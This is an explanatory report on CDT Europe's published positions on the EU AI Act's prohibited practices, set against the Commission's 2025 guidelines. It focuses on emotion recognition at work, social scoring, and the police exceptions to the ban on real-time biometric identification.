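# CDT Europe's submission on the EU AI Act's prohibited practices guidelines

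## What was the consultation about, and what part did CDT Europe play in it?

The AI Act, formally Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. It entered into force on 1 August 2024. Article 5 bans certain uses of AI outright, and those bans have applied since 2 February 2025. The wording leaves many questions open, such as how much harm is "significant" or where a "workplace" ends, so the Act requires the European Commission to publish guidelines on how to interpret it. Before finishing the guidelines, the Commission's AI Office, which helps implement the Act, consulted companies, public authorities, researchers and civil society groups through a questionnaire open from 13 November to 11 December 2024.

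The Center for Democracy & Technology Europe (CDT Europe), a digital rights group in Brussels, had worked on the Act since before lawmakers agreed on its text. Searches found neither its answer to the questionnaire nor any record that it sent one, but they could not cover all of its website, cdt.org, which may hold a copy. Its other publications are therefore the only available source for its views on Article 5. They can show what it wanted from the law, but not what, if anything, it told the AI Office that winter.

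### The bans in Article 5

Article 5 began with eight bans, which the European Commission (2024) summarised in its questionnaire. They cover:

- **Manipulation:** AI that uses subliminal, manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour in a way likely to cause significant harm.
- **Exploiting vulnerabilities:** AI that does the same by taking advantage of someone's age, disability or social or economic situation.
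- **Social scoring:** rating people over time by their behaviour or personal traits, where the score leads to unjustified, disproportionate or unrelated bad treatment.
- **Individual crime prediction:** assessing the risk that a person will commit an offence solely from profiling or personality traits.
- **Face scraping:** collecting facial images indiscriminately from the internet or CCTV to build facial recognition databases.
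- **Emotion recognition:** inferring people's emotions from biometric data, such as face or voice, at work or in education, except for medical or safety reasons.
- **Biometric categorisation:** sorting individuals by their biometric data to infer their race, their religion or philosophy, their politics, whether they belong to a trade union, or their sexual orientation or sex life.
- **Real-time remote biometric identification:** identifying people at a distance, without significant delay, in publicly accessible places for law enforcement, with three exceptions.

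Each ban in Article 5 applies only to systems that meet all of its conditions. For social scoring, someone must rate people over a period of time, the rating must be based on their behaviour or traits, and the score itself must cause bad treatment of a kind the article describes. The interpretation of a single phrase can therefore decide whether a whole class of products stays on the market. Systems that fall outside Article 5 may still be covered by data protection or discrimination law. Most of the bans apply to both providers, who develop or sell a system, and deployers, who use it. The ban on real-time identification, however, covers only use, so it applies only to deployers.

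Companies that break Article 5 can be fined up to €35 million or 7% of their worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* explains. The penalties took effect on 2 August 2025, six months after the bans, according to *European Commission Publishes Guidance on Prohibited AI Practices*, a briefing by the law firm Paul, Weiss.

After the bans, the Act's next strictest category is high-risk systems, which it allows but subjects to duties such as registration, oversight and risk management. A system that falls under an exception to a ban is still regulated as high-risk. For example, an employer that reads its office workers' moods from camera footage breaks Article 5, but a system that infers emotions for medical treatment is high-risk and has to meet requirements on accuracy, reliability and safety. Likewise, when an exception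 allows police to use real-time identification, the high-risk rules and further safeguards apply.

The AI Office held its consultation before the Digital Omnibus was proposed. This amendment, in force since 27 July 2026, added another ban to the Act. The ban covers AI-generated child sexual abuse material and "nudification" apps, which use AI to make fake nude images of real people. It has applied since 2 December 2026, as the European Commission announced that month in *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying*. The amendment also postponed the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, according to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, which The National Law Review published in July 2026.

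### The legal standing of the guidelines

Article 96 of the Act requires the Commission to write guidelines on applying the law in practice, including on the Article 5 bans. The Commission published its guidelines on the bans on 4 February 2025, two days after the bans began to apply and eight weeks after the consultation closed.

The Commission published an approved draft that day. Wilson Sonsini, another law firm, wrote in *EU Commission Issues Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices Under EU AI Act* (2025) that the guidelines had yet to be formally adopted and that it expected adoption soon. The Commission's announcement gives no separate adoption date. The closest definite date is 29 July 2025, when the guidelines became available in all the EU's official languages, according to the *Prohibited practices* page of the Bundesnetzagentur, the German regulator.

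The guidelines are not binding. In *Commission publishes the Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence (AI) practices* (2025), the European Commission describes them as its own interpretation and leaves authoritative readings to the Court of Justice of the European Union. A company that follows them could still lose in court, and a national authority could depart from them. They still carry weight in practice. Paul, Weiss expected authorities and courts to find them persuasive, and the Future of Privacy Forum calls supervision of the Act "highly fragmented and decentralized", which makes a shared reading more useful to the national supervisory bodies. Until the Court rules on a given phrase, most companies will plan around the Commission's reading, so civil society groups and industry both had reason to care about what went into it.

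### What the AI Office asked

The AI Office set narrow terms for the consultation. In the opening notice, *Commission launches consultation on AI Act prohibitions and AI system definition* (2024), the European Commission pointed out that the Act had already fixed the legal concepts, and asked for practical examples and points that needed clarification. A group that thought a ban was too weak could argue for a broad reading of its wording, but could not use the consultation to change it.

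The questionnaire had two parts and 31 numbered questions. Two questions covered the definition of an "AI system", which determines whether the Act applies to a piece of software. The other 29 covered the bans in Article 5 one by one, and the last of these was about how the bans fit with other EU law. For most bans, respondents ticked the conditions they thought needed clarifying and explained why. They then described a real system they thought met every condition, and another whose status they were unsure of. Where a ban had a notable exception, as with emotion recognition and crime prediction, the AI Office also asked for examples of systems that might benefit from it.

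The section on real-time identification departed from this pattern by not asking for a system that plainly broke the ban. It asked about doubtful cases, systems that might fit one of the exceptions, and the conditions and safeguards attached to those exceptions. A critic of police facial recognition could still argue against it in the free-text boxes, but the questions steered respondents towards the exceptions. The consultation also contained at least one slip that suggests haste, a reference to "harmful manipulation and deception" in the tick-box question on crime prediction.

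Each free-text answer on the bans was limited to 1,500 characters, or about 230 words. There were 31 such boxes across the two parts, so an organisation could write about 46,500 characters in total. Three of the boxes covered social scoring and four covered emotion recognition. That is enough space for a few cases on each topic, but hardly enough for a legal argument with citations.

Respondents could leave boxes blank. The Dutch Interior Ministry, answering for the central government and for associations of municipalities, provinces and water authorities, wrote nothing in the boxes on manipulation. On social scoring it wrote two sentences, asking what "a certain period of time" meant. It wrote more about face scraping, naming the company Clearview as a clear example of what the ban covers and asking whether the ban would also cover a database of scraped faces that a developer used only to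 train a model.

Instead of draft guidelines, the AI Office published a questionnaire with a proposed outline for each ban and a short interpretation of each condition. Some of these interpretations settled a lot about what the bans would cover. For example, "emotions" would have a broad meaning but exclude physical states such as pain and fatigue, and obvious expressions such as a smile. Crime prediction would not include forecasts about places or events. The questionnaire was in effect a partial draft, detailed enough to show a careful reader the Commission's likely approach, but it lacked most of the worked examples that make guidelines useful to a company with a particular product.

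### Who answered

The Commission hired the Centre for European Policy Studies (CEPS), a Brussels think tank, to analyse the replies. Malta's data protection authority (IDPC) reported the study's release in *European Commission releases analysis of stakeholder feedback* (2025), dated 14 May. This was three months after the guidelines came out, so the public learned who had shaped the consultation only afterwards.

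CEPS's *Analysis of EU AI Office stakeholder consultations* (2025) counts 88 questions where the questionnaire has 31, because CEPS numbered every field separately. Of the 88, 21 concern the respondent's identity, location and privacy preferences, and the other 67 concern the substance of the consultation. CEPS counted the answers to tick-box questions and summarised recurring themes in the free-text answers.

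According to CEPS, industry organisations, AI providers and deployers together made up 47.2% of respondents, and ordinary citizens 5.74%. These percentages imply roughly 380 respondents, about 22 of them ordinary citizens. CEPS concluded that the consultation may not fully represent those most affected by AI systems.

| How respondents described themselves | Share |
|---|---|
| Other industry organisation | 20.9% |
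| Provider of an AI system | 15.1% |
| Civil society organisation | 14.1% |
| Other | 13.3% |
| Deployer of an AI system | 11.2% |
| Academia | 10.7% |
| Public authority | 8.09% |
| Citizen | 5.74% |

The skew is real, but the shares are only a rough measure of influence. A deployer is anyone who uses an AI system in a professional capacity, and need not be a business. More than 18% of respondents sent collective answers, so one reply could represent dozens of organisations, as the Dutch one did. The small number of citizens also doesn't mean that nobody argued for their interests, since civil society groups sent about 54 replies. CEPS names Access Now, the Electronic Frontier Foundation and the European consumer organisation BEUC among the respondents, along with Microsoft and the French Banking Federation. It doesn't name CDT Europe, but these were examples chosen to show the range of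 respondents, so the omission is little evidence of whether CDT Europe replied.

The counts also don't show whether respondents wanted narrower or wider bans. On manipulation, 204 asked for clarification of the banned techniques and 193 for clarification of "significant harm", but an advertiser who wants to limit the ban and a campaigner who wants to extend it would tick the same box. In the written answers, many respondents wanted assurance that nudging and targeted advertising would stay legal, while others gave social media recommendation algorithms as examples of the manipulation that Article 5 forbids.

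The consultation was meant to gather examples, but only 26.4% of respondents said they knew of a system that met all the conditions of this ban. Another 34.7% said they did not, and the rest left the question blank. Across the other bans, CEPS found particular concern about emotion recognition, biometric categorisation and social scoring. It also described a strong consensus that the guidelines should separate legitimate uses from prohibited ones, though such general agreement does not settle where the line should fall.

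### Complaints about the process

On 16 January 2025, while the Commission was still working on the guidelines, two coalitions of campaign groups published a joint statement. European Digital Rights (EDRi), a network of such groups, has a copy on its website titled *Human rights and justice must be at the heart*. Most of the statement is about the bans themselves, which it asks the Commission to interpret broadly. It ends by criticising the consultation for giving too little notice and too little time, providing no draft to comment on and no accessible formats for feedback, and setting strict character limits for answers to complicated and sometimes leading questions.

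The questionnaire supports much of this criticism. Four weeks is a short time to respond on eight bans and a definition, particularly for small organisations. The groups' example of a leading question is also fair, since Question 2 asked only for software that should fall outside the definition of an AI system, and no matching question asked for software that should fall inside it. Respondents could argue for a wide definition under Question 1, but it gave them a single box for all seven parts of the definition. The charge of leading questions applies less to those on the bans, since most of them invited examples of systems that break the law.

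The coalitions had enough material to criticise specific passages, which also partly qualifies the complaint about the missing draft. They asked the Commission to delete its proposed definition of a facial recognition database, arguing that companies that store web addresses instead of facial images could fall outside it. They also accused the AI Office of misreading the Act on biometric categorisation by extending an exception for law enforcement to other fields. A full draft would have let them criticise the Commission's examples as well.

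CDT Europe did not sign the statement, and neither EDRi's copy nor the one in ARTICLE 19's *EU* statement lists it. EDRi's copy names 23 organisations and four individuals. ARTICLE 19's lacks two of those organisations, the Association for Technology and Internet and Liga for Mensenrechten, which may have joined later. Agence Europe's news report on the statement, *NGOs call on European Commission to prioritise fundamental rights*, counted 21 signatories. Groups stay off joint letters for reasons such as timing and a preference for their own wording, so CDT Europe's absence doesn't show that it disagreed, but the coalitions' demands can't be taken as its own.

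### CDT Europe

CDT Europe is the Brussels branch of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a Washington non-profit that advocates for digital rights. It describes its work as research and advocacy to uphold human rights in technology policy, and says it favours "robust, technically-informed solutions" for governing AI. Its aims are therefore close to those of the groups behind the joint statement.

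CDT Europe was working on the Act well before the consultation. In February 2023, while EU lawmakers were still negotiating the text, it published advice on remote biometric identification. The trade publication Biometric Update reported in *Recommendations on remote biometric identification from CDT Europe* that the group had lost its enthusiasm for the bill because the ban on biometric surveillance in public places had so many exemptions and the bill lacked a rights-based approach. CDT Europe also joined EDRi in challenging the definition of remote biometric identification. This is a useful guide to its thinking on police use, but lawmakers later changed the bill's wording, so it does not show how CDT Europe read the final exceptions or which of them it thought guidelines could still narrow.

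The group also ran a regular newsletter on European AI policy. *CDT Europe's AI Bulletin* for July 2023 (Ceraulo and Reis, 2023) covered the opening of the trilogues, the closed negotiations in which the EU's institutions agree on the final text of a law. The bulletins were meant to keep readers up to date, so they are better evidence of what CDT Europe was watching than of what it asked for.

CDT Europe's *Code of Practice First Draft CDT submission* (2024) is the closest in time to the consultation. It dates from December 2024, the month the Article 5 questionnaire closed, and responds to another AI Office project, a code of practice for companies that build general-purpose AI models. CDT Europe commended the Commission and the drafters for their efforts and gave detailed comments, in two separate documents, on putting protections for fundamental rights and transparency into practice. The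 code deals with different obligations, so these comments do not show CDT Europe's position on the bans. They do show that the group was advising the AI Office that month, which makes it plausible that it also answered the questionnaire.

In 2026, CDT Europe also responded to the Commission's draft guidelines on which systems count as high-risk under the Act. CADE's *CDT Europe calls for revisions to the European Commission's draft guidance* reports that it asked for clearer interpretations of key provisions and warned that several of the Commission's examples could lead to the law being applied inconsistently.

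## What did CDT Europe say about emotion recognition and social scoring, and what did the guidelines decide?

CDT Europe wrote about these two bans in two briefs. In March 2024, eight months before the consultation questionnaire opened, *An Overview* (Lazaro Cabrera and McGowan, 2024) introduced the Act as a whole. In April 2025, two months after the guidelines came out, *AI at Work* (Lazaro Cabrera and Maier, 2025) examined what the Act does for employees. Neither brief is evidence of what CDT Europe told the AI Office. *AI at Work* responds to the finished guidelines, so CDT Europe had not necessarily asked for the passages that Lazaro Cabrera and Maier welcomed.

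In their March 2024 brief, Lazaro Cabrera and McGowan sorted the eight bans into two groups. Some, including the ban on social scoring, depend on a system's actual or likely effects, while others, including the ban on emotion recognition, depend on what a system does, whatever the consequences. An employee whose boss reads her moods by camera therefore doesn't have to show that it harmed her, whereas social scoring is legal unless it leads to a particular kind of bad treatment. They also doubted whether "prohibition" was the right word for some of the eight, given how broad the exceptions were.

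### Emotion recognition

Article 5(1)(f) bans emotion recognition at work and in education. Recital 44, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, justifies the ban on the grounds that the science is doubtful, because people express emotions differently across cultures and situations, and that workers and students are in a weak position to refuse. The technology remains legal outside those two settings, which is the first takeaway in the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under EU AI Act*.

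CDT Europe's 2024 overview only summarised the ban on emotion recognition. In April 2025, Lazaro Cabrera and Maier endorsed the ban's premise, calling it well established that the technology is unreliable, and described emotion recognition as "(Mostly) prohibited" in employment. They noted that the Act defines emotion recognition by a system's purpose rather than its capability, which could let a company sell mood-reading software under another description. The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025) partly close this gap in a footnote to paragraph 242, under which capability is enough to meet the definition when a company puts a system on the market.

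Article 5(1)(f) does not mention biometric data, but paragraph 245 of the Commission's guidelines limits the ban to systems that infer emotions from such data. The Commission took this condition from the Act's general definition of emotion recognition systems so that the ban would match the rules on high-risk systems and transparency. The ban is therefore narrower than its wording suggests. It covers software that infers a mood from typing rhythm, facial expression or posture, but not software that infers one from written words (paragraph 251). An employer could run sentiment analysis on staff emails without breaking the ban, though data protection law would still apply. Lazaro Cabrera and Maier used the same definition and did not object to it.

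Within those limits, the European Commission reads "emotions" widely. It treats the Act's list, which runs from happiness to contempt, as a set of examples (paragraph 247), and companies can't escape the ban by calling anger an "attitude" (paragraph 248). Under paragraph 249, a broadcaster may count how often its newsreaders smile at the camera, because a smile is a visible movement of the face, but software that labels a newsreader as happy has inferred an emotion. Physical states don't count as emotions either, as the questionnaire had proposed, so a haulage firm may use AI to detect that a driver is getting tired.

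The guidelines also define "workplace" broadly. Paragraph 254 covers any physical or virtual space where people work, including shops, cars and stadiums, and protects contractors, trainees, volunteers and job applicants as well as employees. Paragraph 255 treats education just as broadly, including schools, vocational courses and admissions tests. A language app that infers emotions is legal for private use, but not when a school requires its students to use it. Exam software may track a student's gaze to catch cheating, as long as it doesn't also infer anxiety.

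The Bundesnetzagentur, the German regulator, gives AI that monitors the attention of students or teachers as an example of a banned system. The Commission also counts inferring students' "interest and attention" as a breach when a school does it through emotion recognition, although attention is not obviously an emotion and resembles none of the feelings on the Act's list. The German example leaves out the emotion recognition condition, so a school that relied on it alone might avoid some gaze-tracking tools that the guidelines allow.

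The medical and safety exceptions are where the European Commission is strictest:

- Therapeutic use means use of a certified medical device, and a system that looks for burnout or depression among staff remains illegal (paragraph 257).
- Safety means protecting life and health, so an employer can't invoke it to prevent theft or fraud (paragraph 258).
- Any use must be strictly necessary, limited in time and scale, and come with safeguards. The employer must also consider whether something less intrusive would work (paragraph 259).
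- The employer must have an explicit need and may not reuse the data for anything else (paragraph 260).

The remaining exception is fairly narrow. The Commission's examples include helping autistic employees or students, and measuring stress or lack of concentration in someone who handles dangerous machines or chemicals.

### The call centre example

Suppose a call centre uses software on every call to detect anger in the voices of both the agent and the caller. Article 5 treats the two people differently.

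Using the system on the agent meets every condition of the ban. It infers an emotion from her voice, which is biometric data, and she is at work, even if she takes calls from home. The centre's reason is to check service quality, which is neither a medical nor a safety purpose. In paragraph 254, the European Commission illustrates the ban with almost exactly this case. Presenting the software as a wellbeing check would not exempt it, since paragraph 257 rules out general monitoring of stress.

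The caller is a customer, so Article 5(1)(f) does not protect him. The Commission suggests the system could help staff cope with angry callers. The system is still high-risk, but the duties for high-risk systems do not apply yet, so the caller depends largely on other law, such as data protection. The bans on manipulation and exploitation could also apply if the centre used his mood against him and the bans' other conditions were met.

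| What the call centre does | Position under the guidelines | Paragraphs |
|---|---|---|
| Tracks anger in agents' voices | Illegal | 254 |
| Does this only to train the agents, with no effect on their jobs | Legal | 254 |
| Tracks anger in callers' voices | Legal, but high-risk | 254, 266 |
| Infers agents' moods from written chats alone | Outside the ban | 251, 265 |
| Detects that agents are tired | Outside the ban | 249, 261 |

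The second row covers one of CDT Europe's two objections. The guidelines allow emotion recognition for personal training if the results don't reach human resources staff and can't affect the trainee's assessment, promotion or work relationship. Lazaro Cabrera and Maier replied that the ban contains no such exception, and that the exception lets employers require workers to undergo emotion recognition. Even if the results stay private, an outside training company could tell the employer who took part.

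They are right about the text, which makes exceptions only for medical and safety reasons. Technology's Legal Edge's *EU AI Act spotlight on emotional recognition systems in the workplace* (2025), a law-firm blog post from the same month, likewise found no training exemption in the Act's articles or recitals. The practical complaint is a little weaker, because the guidelines forbid employers to let the system affect the work relationship, and punishing someone for skipping the training would do that. But the employee would have to find out and prove that this was why she was punished, and the guidelines don't explain how she could. A call centre that relies on this passage also takes a legal risk, because the guidelines don't bind the courts.

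In paragraphs 267 to 270 of the guidelines, the European Commission discusses systems that scan a stadium or station for angry faces and inevitably pick up security staff, who are at work. The Commission places such systems outside the ban because employees are not their main target, but it tells operators to use safeguards against screening staff and to ensure that employees suffer no adverse effects. Lazaro Cabrera and Maier also objected to this, saying that people who work at a sports stadium could therefore still lawfully be subject to emotion recognition.

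This carve-out may matter beyond stadiums. When a supermarket uses cameras to spot likely robbers, paragraph 254 requires it to ensure that it tracks no employees. But paragraph 270 accepts that some systems, including voice monitors for emergency calls, can't avoid picking up employees. A commercial call centre could use the main-target test to argue that its software, like those monitors, is aimed at callers and picks up agents only by accident. That argument would be weak if the centre could separate the two voices, which is often possible when each is on its own audio channel.

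CDT Europe and the Commission partly agreed on emotion recognition. Lazaro Cabrera and Maier welcomed the protection of job applicants and the narrow reading of the medical and safety exceptions. Together, these cover most of the situations an employee is likely to meet. CDT Europe and the Commission disagreed on the two carve-outs.

The Dutch data protection authority opened its own consultation on the emotion recognition ban on 31 October 2024. Another rights group, the Electronic Privacy Information Center in Washington (EPIC, 2024), replied on 17 December. Biometric Update's *EPIC* reported that the group urged the authority to protect students and employees from the harms of emotion recognition.

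### Social scoring

Under Article 5(1)(c), the traits on which a system rates people may be known, inferred or predicted. The ban applies only if the score leads to detrimental or unfavourable treatment. That treatment must either take place in a social context unrelated to the one the data came from or be unjustified or disproportionate to the behaviour, though it may meet both conditions. The Future of Privacy Forum calls the ban "contextual" because the same score can be legal in one setting and illegal in another.

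In March 2024 Lazaro Cabrera and McGowan wrote that the effects-based bans generally have high thresholds, and that the social scoring ban "can be read as requiring a showing of detrimental or unfavourable treatment", terms that the Act does not define. If that reading were right, and a victim had to prove actual harm, the ban would mostly apply after the harm had happened. They pointed out the problem with the threshold but did not propose a solution.

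The guidelines still require a showing of detrimental or unfavourable treatment, but the threshold is much lower than CDT Europe had feared. The European Commission supplies the missing definitions in paragraph 165. "Detrimental" treatment involves some harm, while "unfavourable" treatment only means treating someone worse than others, for instance by singling them out for a fraud inspection. Under paragraph 160, the harm need not have happened yet if the system is intended to cause it or capable of causing it. Paragraph 169 adds that rewarding some people can count as treating the rest unfavourably. Under paragraph 171, it is up to the provider and deployer to show that their scoring is legitimate when an authority investigates.

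The guidelines also define the other conditions broadly. The ban covers both public bodies and private companies (paragraph 170). "Social behaviour" can include volunteering, paying debts, obeying traffic rules and dealings with the police (paragraph 157), and personal characteristics include health, income and the type of car someone drives (paragraph 158). The Commission set no minimum length for "a certain period of time", the phrase that puzzled the Dutch Interior Ministry. It only suggests that a one-off rating from a single context is not enough (paragraph 155), so a company with a few weeks of data would still have to guess whether that is long enough.

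CDT Europe wrote about the ban again in April 2025, this time from the employee's perspective. Lazaro Cabrera and Maier thought the second test was more relevant at work than the first, and gave the example of someone fired or demoted for seeming introverted or aloof. They said the ban applies case by case. They also noted that in paragraph 175 the Commission lists "specific employee evaluations" among the practices that are not illegal in themselves. They read this as a signal that employers may use social scoring in evaluations, with a warning that doing so is illegal if it meets all the conditions of the ban.

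That is a fair reading, but the passage does not create an exemption like the one for training. It repeats recital 31, which protects lawful evaluation for a specific purpose, and paragraph 176 limits that protection to scoring that uses data from a related context and leads to justified, proportionate treatment. The ban never covered employers who meet those conditions. The greater danger is that employers will rely on the reassurance without checking the conditions. CDT Europe and the Commission largely agree on what this ban means, and their remaining difference is over how much reassurance the guidelines should have offered.

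### The welfare agency example

A welfare agency pays household allowances and uses AI to estimate which claimants are likely committing fraud. Besides the claim itself, the system considers the nationality of the claimant's spouse, whether the household has an internet connection, and the claimant's behavior on social platforms and performance at work. The agency sends inspectors to the claimants with the highest scores.

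The European Commission gives a nearly identical example in paragraph 166 as a breach of the first test. The extra data come from parts of the claimant's life with no apparent connection to the allowance, and the inspection is unfavourable treatment even if she keeps her money. The ban still applies when a caseworker makes the decision, provided the score plays a sufficiently important part in it (paragraph 161). It can also apply when an organisation buys the score from a contractor (paragraph 162).

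If the agency used only lawfully collected data that are relevant to the allowance, it could keep looking for fraud, which the Commission accepts as a legitimate aim. It would still have to pass the second test, which requires penalties to be proportionate to what the claimant did. In paragraph 168's example of how badly this can go wrong, a tax authority scores parents on factors such as low income and dual nationality, stops their childcare benefit, demands repayment and denies them the usual arrangements for paying off debts. A footnote links the example to the Dutch childcare benefits scandal.

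The guidelines never state outright that a statistical link is not enough to make data relevant under the first test. An agency might find that households without an internet connection commit more fraud, and argue that this makes the data relevant. The Commission's examples suggest that this argument is wrong, since the Commission treats such data as unrelated without considering whether they predict anything. But an agency with good figures would probably still try the argument in court.

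### Credit, insurance and other requests

Whether credit scoring is allowed depends heavily on the data used. A lender may score customers on income, spending and other financial circumstances if it follows consumer protection law (paragraph 177). A private credit agency that decides on housing loans using unrelated personal characteristics breaks the ban (paragraph 170). The European Commission notes that other EU law already forbids lenders to take information from social networks for consumer loans (paragraph 182).

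Under the guidelines, an insurer also breaks the social scoring ban if it prices life insurance using unrelated spending data obtained from a bank. A car insurer may charge more when a device in the car shows that the driver speeds, as long as the increase is proportionate. Companies may also check customers for financial fraud using transaction records and other relevant data. These passages are weak evidence that lobbying changed the guidelines. They suit the financial industry, and the French Banking Federation responded to the consultation, but recital 31 of the Act already protected lawful evaluation.

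The coalitions' joint statement of January 2025 asked the Commission to make clear that the ban on social scoring includes "existing social scoring practices in Europe, especially in welfare and migration procedures", as quoted by Agence Europe. CAIDP Europe, part of the Center for AI and Digital Policy, asked the Dutch data protection authority for an unambiguous ban without loopholes. Both requests went further than CDT Europe's two briefs, which explained the limits of the ban but did not ask the Commission to extend it to particular practices.

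The coalitions got much of what they wanted on welfare. Several of the European Commission's examples of illegal scoring come from benefits and public employment services, and some closely resemble real systems, including a Polish one that profiled unemployed people. The result on migration is mixed. Under paragraph 155, the ban may apply to an authority that uses cameras and motion sensors in refugee camps to judge who is likely to abscond. But paragraph 177 allows authorities to use data from such camps, including how well people complied with the rules, to make decisions about resettlement or employment if they follow EU migration law and the treatment is justified and proportionate.

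## What did CDT Europe say about the exceptions for police, and what did the guidelines decide?

CDT Europe published two briefs on police surveillance before the consultation opened. *The Human Rights Risks of Facial Recognition AI Tech in Policing* (2023) dates from the negotiations on the Act. Lazaro Cabrera examined the final text in *Privacy and Surveillance* (May 2024) and concluded that the exceptions to the ban on real-time identification "threaten to swallow the rule".

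### How the ban on real-time identification works

Article 5(1)(h) forbids police to use systems in public places that compare people's faces, voices or gaits with a database without their active involvement. The ban doesn't cover airport passport gates, because travellers take an active part in the check. It does cover companies acting on police instructions. A shopping mall that uses live facial recognition to look for shoplifters therefore breaks Article 5 if it does so on police instructions, but not if it acts on its own behalf.

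The three exceptions allow police to use real-time identification when it is strictly necessary to:

- find victims of abduction, trafficking or sexual exploitation, or missing persons
- prevent a specific, substantial and imminent threat to someone's life or physical safety, or a genuine threat of a terrorist attack
- locate or identify someone suspected of a crime listed in Annex II of the Act, such as murder, rape or drug trafficking, if the maximum sentence in that country is at least four years.

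These exceptions apply only if a member state passes a law permitting them, and it may permit all three, some or none. The police must then assess the system's impact on fundamental rights and register the system in a non-public section of an EU database. A court or independent authority must approve each use in advance and limit how long, where and on whom the system is used. In an emergency, police can start scanning before registering the system or getting approval, but they must request approval within 24 hours. If approval is refused, they must stop and delete everything. They must also notify two regulators of each use, and can't make a decision that has an adverse legal effect on someone based only on a match.

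The European Commission tightened several of these safeguards. The 24 hours generally start when the system makes its first comparison (paragraph 401). A prosecutor who supervises the investigation is not independent enough to approve the search (paragraph 392). The data to be deleted include any database the police built for the search (paragraph 404).

The Commission argues that the exceptions are justified because, in a few narrowly defined situations, the public interest outweighs the risk to everyone else's rights (paragraphs 294 and 328). Its examples are a kidnapped child being moved by car, a man with a knife in a park, and an attacker who has killed 12 people at a Christmas market and may have escaped by train. According to CDT Europe, national governments agreed in December 2022 to seek broader exceptions, which would have allowed real-time identification for all offences carrying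 a sentence of at least five years. The final Act has a closed list of crimes instead.

### Filming a protest and matching the faces later

The ban doesn't cover "post" identification, where police compare the images after a significant delay. Lazaro Cabrera warned that police could film a protest and postpone the comparison so that lighter rules apply, and that people would still be afraid to attend. In 2023 CDT Europe had called the distinction between real-time and later use "arbitrary", using much the same example.

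Suppose police film a march with body cameras and want to know who took part, but suspect nobody of a crime. The street is a public place, and the European Commission treats untargeted filming of a demonstration as remote (paragraph 308). If the police run facial recognition software during the march, they break Article 5, because identifying people for attending a protest fits none of the exceptions. Article 5 doesn't apply if they wait until the next day to run it.

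The Act doesn't define "significant delay", but paragraph 310 says that a delay is significant at least when the person has probably left the place where the camera recorded them. At a rally in a square, police would have to wait for people to leave. On a march, though, each person passes a fixed camera in a minute or two, and the Commission doesn't explain whether "the place" means that spot or the whole route. If it means that spot, police could match marchers' faces a few minutes after recording them, throughout the march. A court might well reject this reading, since the same paragraph says that a limited short delay doesn't take a system out of the ban. Paragraph 312 adds that secretly photographing someone and immediately searching a database may also be illegal.

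The joint statement EDRi published in January 2025 called for guidelines that would prevent "the unlawful use of mass biometric surveillance". A fixed minimum delay, such as 24 hours, would have helped, and the Commission could have suggested one because the Act does not specify how long the delay must be. It could not have banned next-day matching, since Article 5(1)(h) covers only real-time use.

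The guidelines give their own protest example in section 10.8. Police want to identify someone who organised a protest without notifying the authorities, an offence punishable by up to six months in prison. They compare street camera footage with photographs on social media. The European Commission concludes that the AI Act does not prohibit this, but says in a footnote that it is "questionable" whether the search is strictly necessary, as data protection law requires. The example is based on *Glukhin v Russia*, a 2023 case in which the European Court of Human Rights ruled that using facial recognition against a protester was disproportionate. The Commission thus confirmed Lazaro Cabrera's reading of the Act, which leaves protesters to rely on other law.

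Her brief compares the rules for the two kinds of identification:

| | Real-time | "Post" |
|---|---|---|
| Permitted purposes | The three exceptions | Any crime, but no untargeted use |
| Approval | Before use, or within 24 hours if urgent | Before use or within 48 hours, but not needed for the first identification of a suspect from verifiable facts |
| Telling regulators | After each use | Records on request, plus annual reports |
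| Enabling national law | Required | Not required |

Lazaro Cabrera argues in her text that police need an impact assessment for "post" identification too, because it is a high-risk use by a public body, but she writes in her table that they don't need one. The reasoning in the text is more convincing.

The rules for "post" identification would stop police from matching an entire crowd without any link to a crime. But the Digital Omnibus postponed them, along with the other high-risk duties, to December 2027, which has made CDT Europe's objection stronger than it was in 2024. Until then, police who identify a whole march the following day appear to break no rule in the AI Act, though they may well break data protection law.

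### Suspects and crowds

Lazaro Cabrera also objected that the exception for serious crimes requires no "objective and verifiable link to an ongoing investigation". Police only need to show that identifying the person is necessary for a potential investigation, so they could identify someone who never faces prosecution. In 2023 CDT Europe had asked that, even for targeted searches, a judge check that police had good reasons to believe the person had committed a listed crime.

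The guidelines largely adopt this. In paragraph 351, the European Commission defines someone as a suspect if there are serious grounds to believe they committed an offence and police have already gathered sufficient evidence against them. The definition doesn't require a formal investigation, but police could hardly gather that evidence without something like one. The Act doesn't define "suspected", so the Commission had a choice and took the stricter option.

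Its examples are also strict. Police at a city festival may not scan everyone who enters in the hope of finding wanted criminals, but they may scan for one man wanted for drug trafficking if they have his photograph, a European arrest warrant and reason to believe he will be there (paragraph 355). In section 10.8, police may not use live facial recognition to look for a burglar because burglary isn't on the list of crimes, even though they have a description from witnesses and have limited the search to one neighbourhood and one weekend.

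The guidelines leave unresolved a more basic disagreement about what counts as a targeted search. The Act allows police to use these systems only to confirm the identity of a "specifically targeted individual". As Lazaro Cabrera pointed out, a system that looks for one person has to scan everyone's face to find him. CDT Europe considers any check on all the faces in a video feed "untargeted" and thinks it should be illegal. It uses "targeted" to mean running one person's picture through a database. The Commission calls a search targeted if police are looking for a particular person, however many passers-by the cameras scan. The permitted festival search meets that definition, though CDT Europe would call it untargeted.

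The Commission requires police to consider the effect on passers-by in their impact assessment (paragraph 376) and says the search area should not normally be a whole city (paragraph 366). The Commission could not have done what CDT Europe wanted, because police could rarely use any of the three exceptions without scanning crowds.

If police know that a terrorist group plans an attack at a certain time and place, but not who will carry it out, they may search for every known member (paragraph 359).

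Police may also install cameras capable of facial recognition without prior approval, since the ban covers only their use. Section 10.8 gives the example of such cameras near places of worship, doctors' offices and venues popular with LGBT+ people. The European Commission says that installing them is legal but that using them to identify people indiscriminately is not. CDT Europe had warned that police could catalogue everyone who attends a mosque. The guidelines forbid this, but a worshipper who sees the camera cannot easily tell whether the software is running.

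### Borders

The Act's definition of publicly accessible spaces leaves out border control. Lazaro Cabrera objected that people at borders are especially vulnerable and that abuses there are hard to identify and remedy. National governments had sought the exclusion in December 2022, and CDT Europe had urged the European Parliament to reject it.

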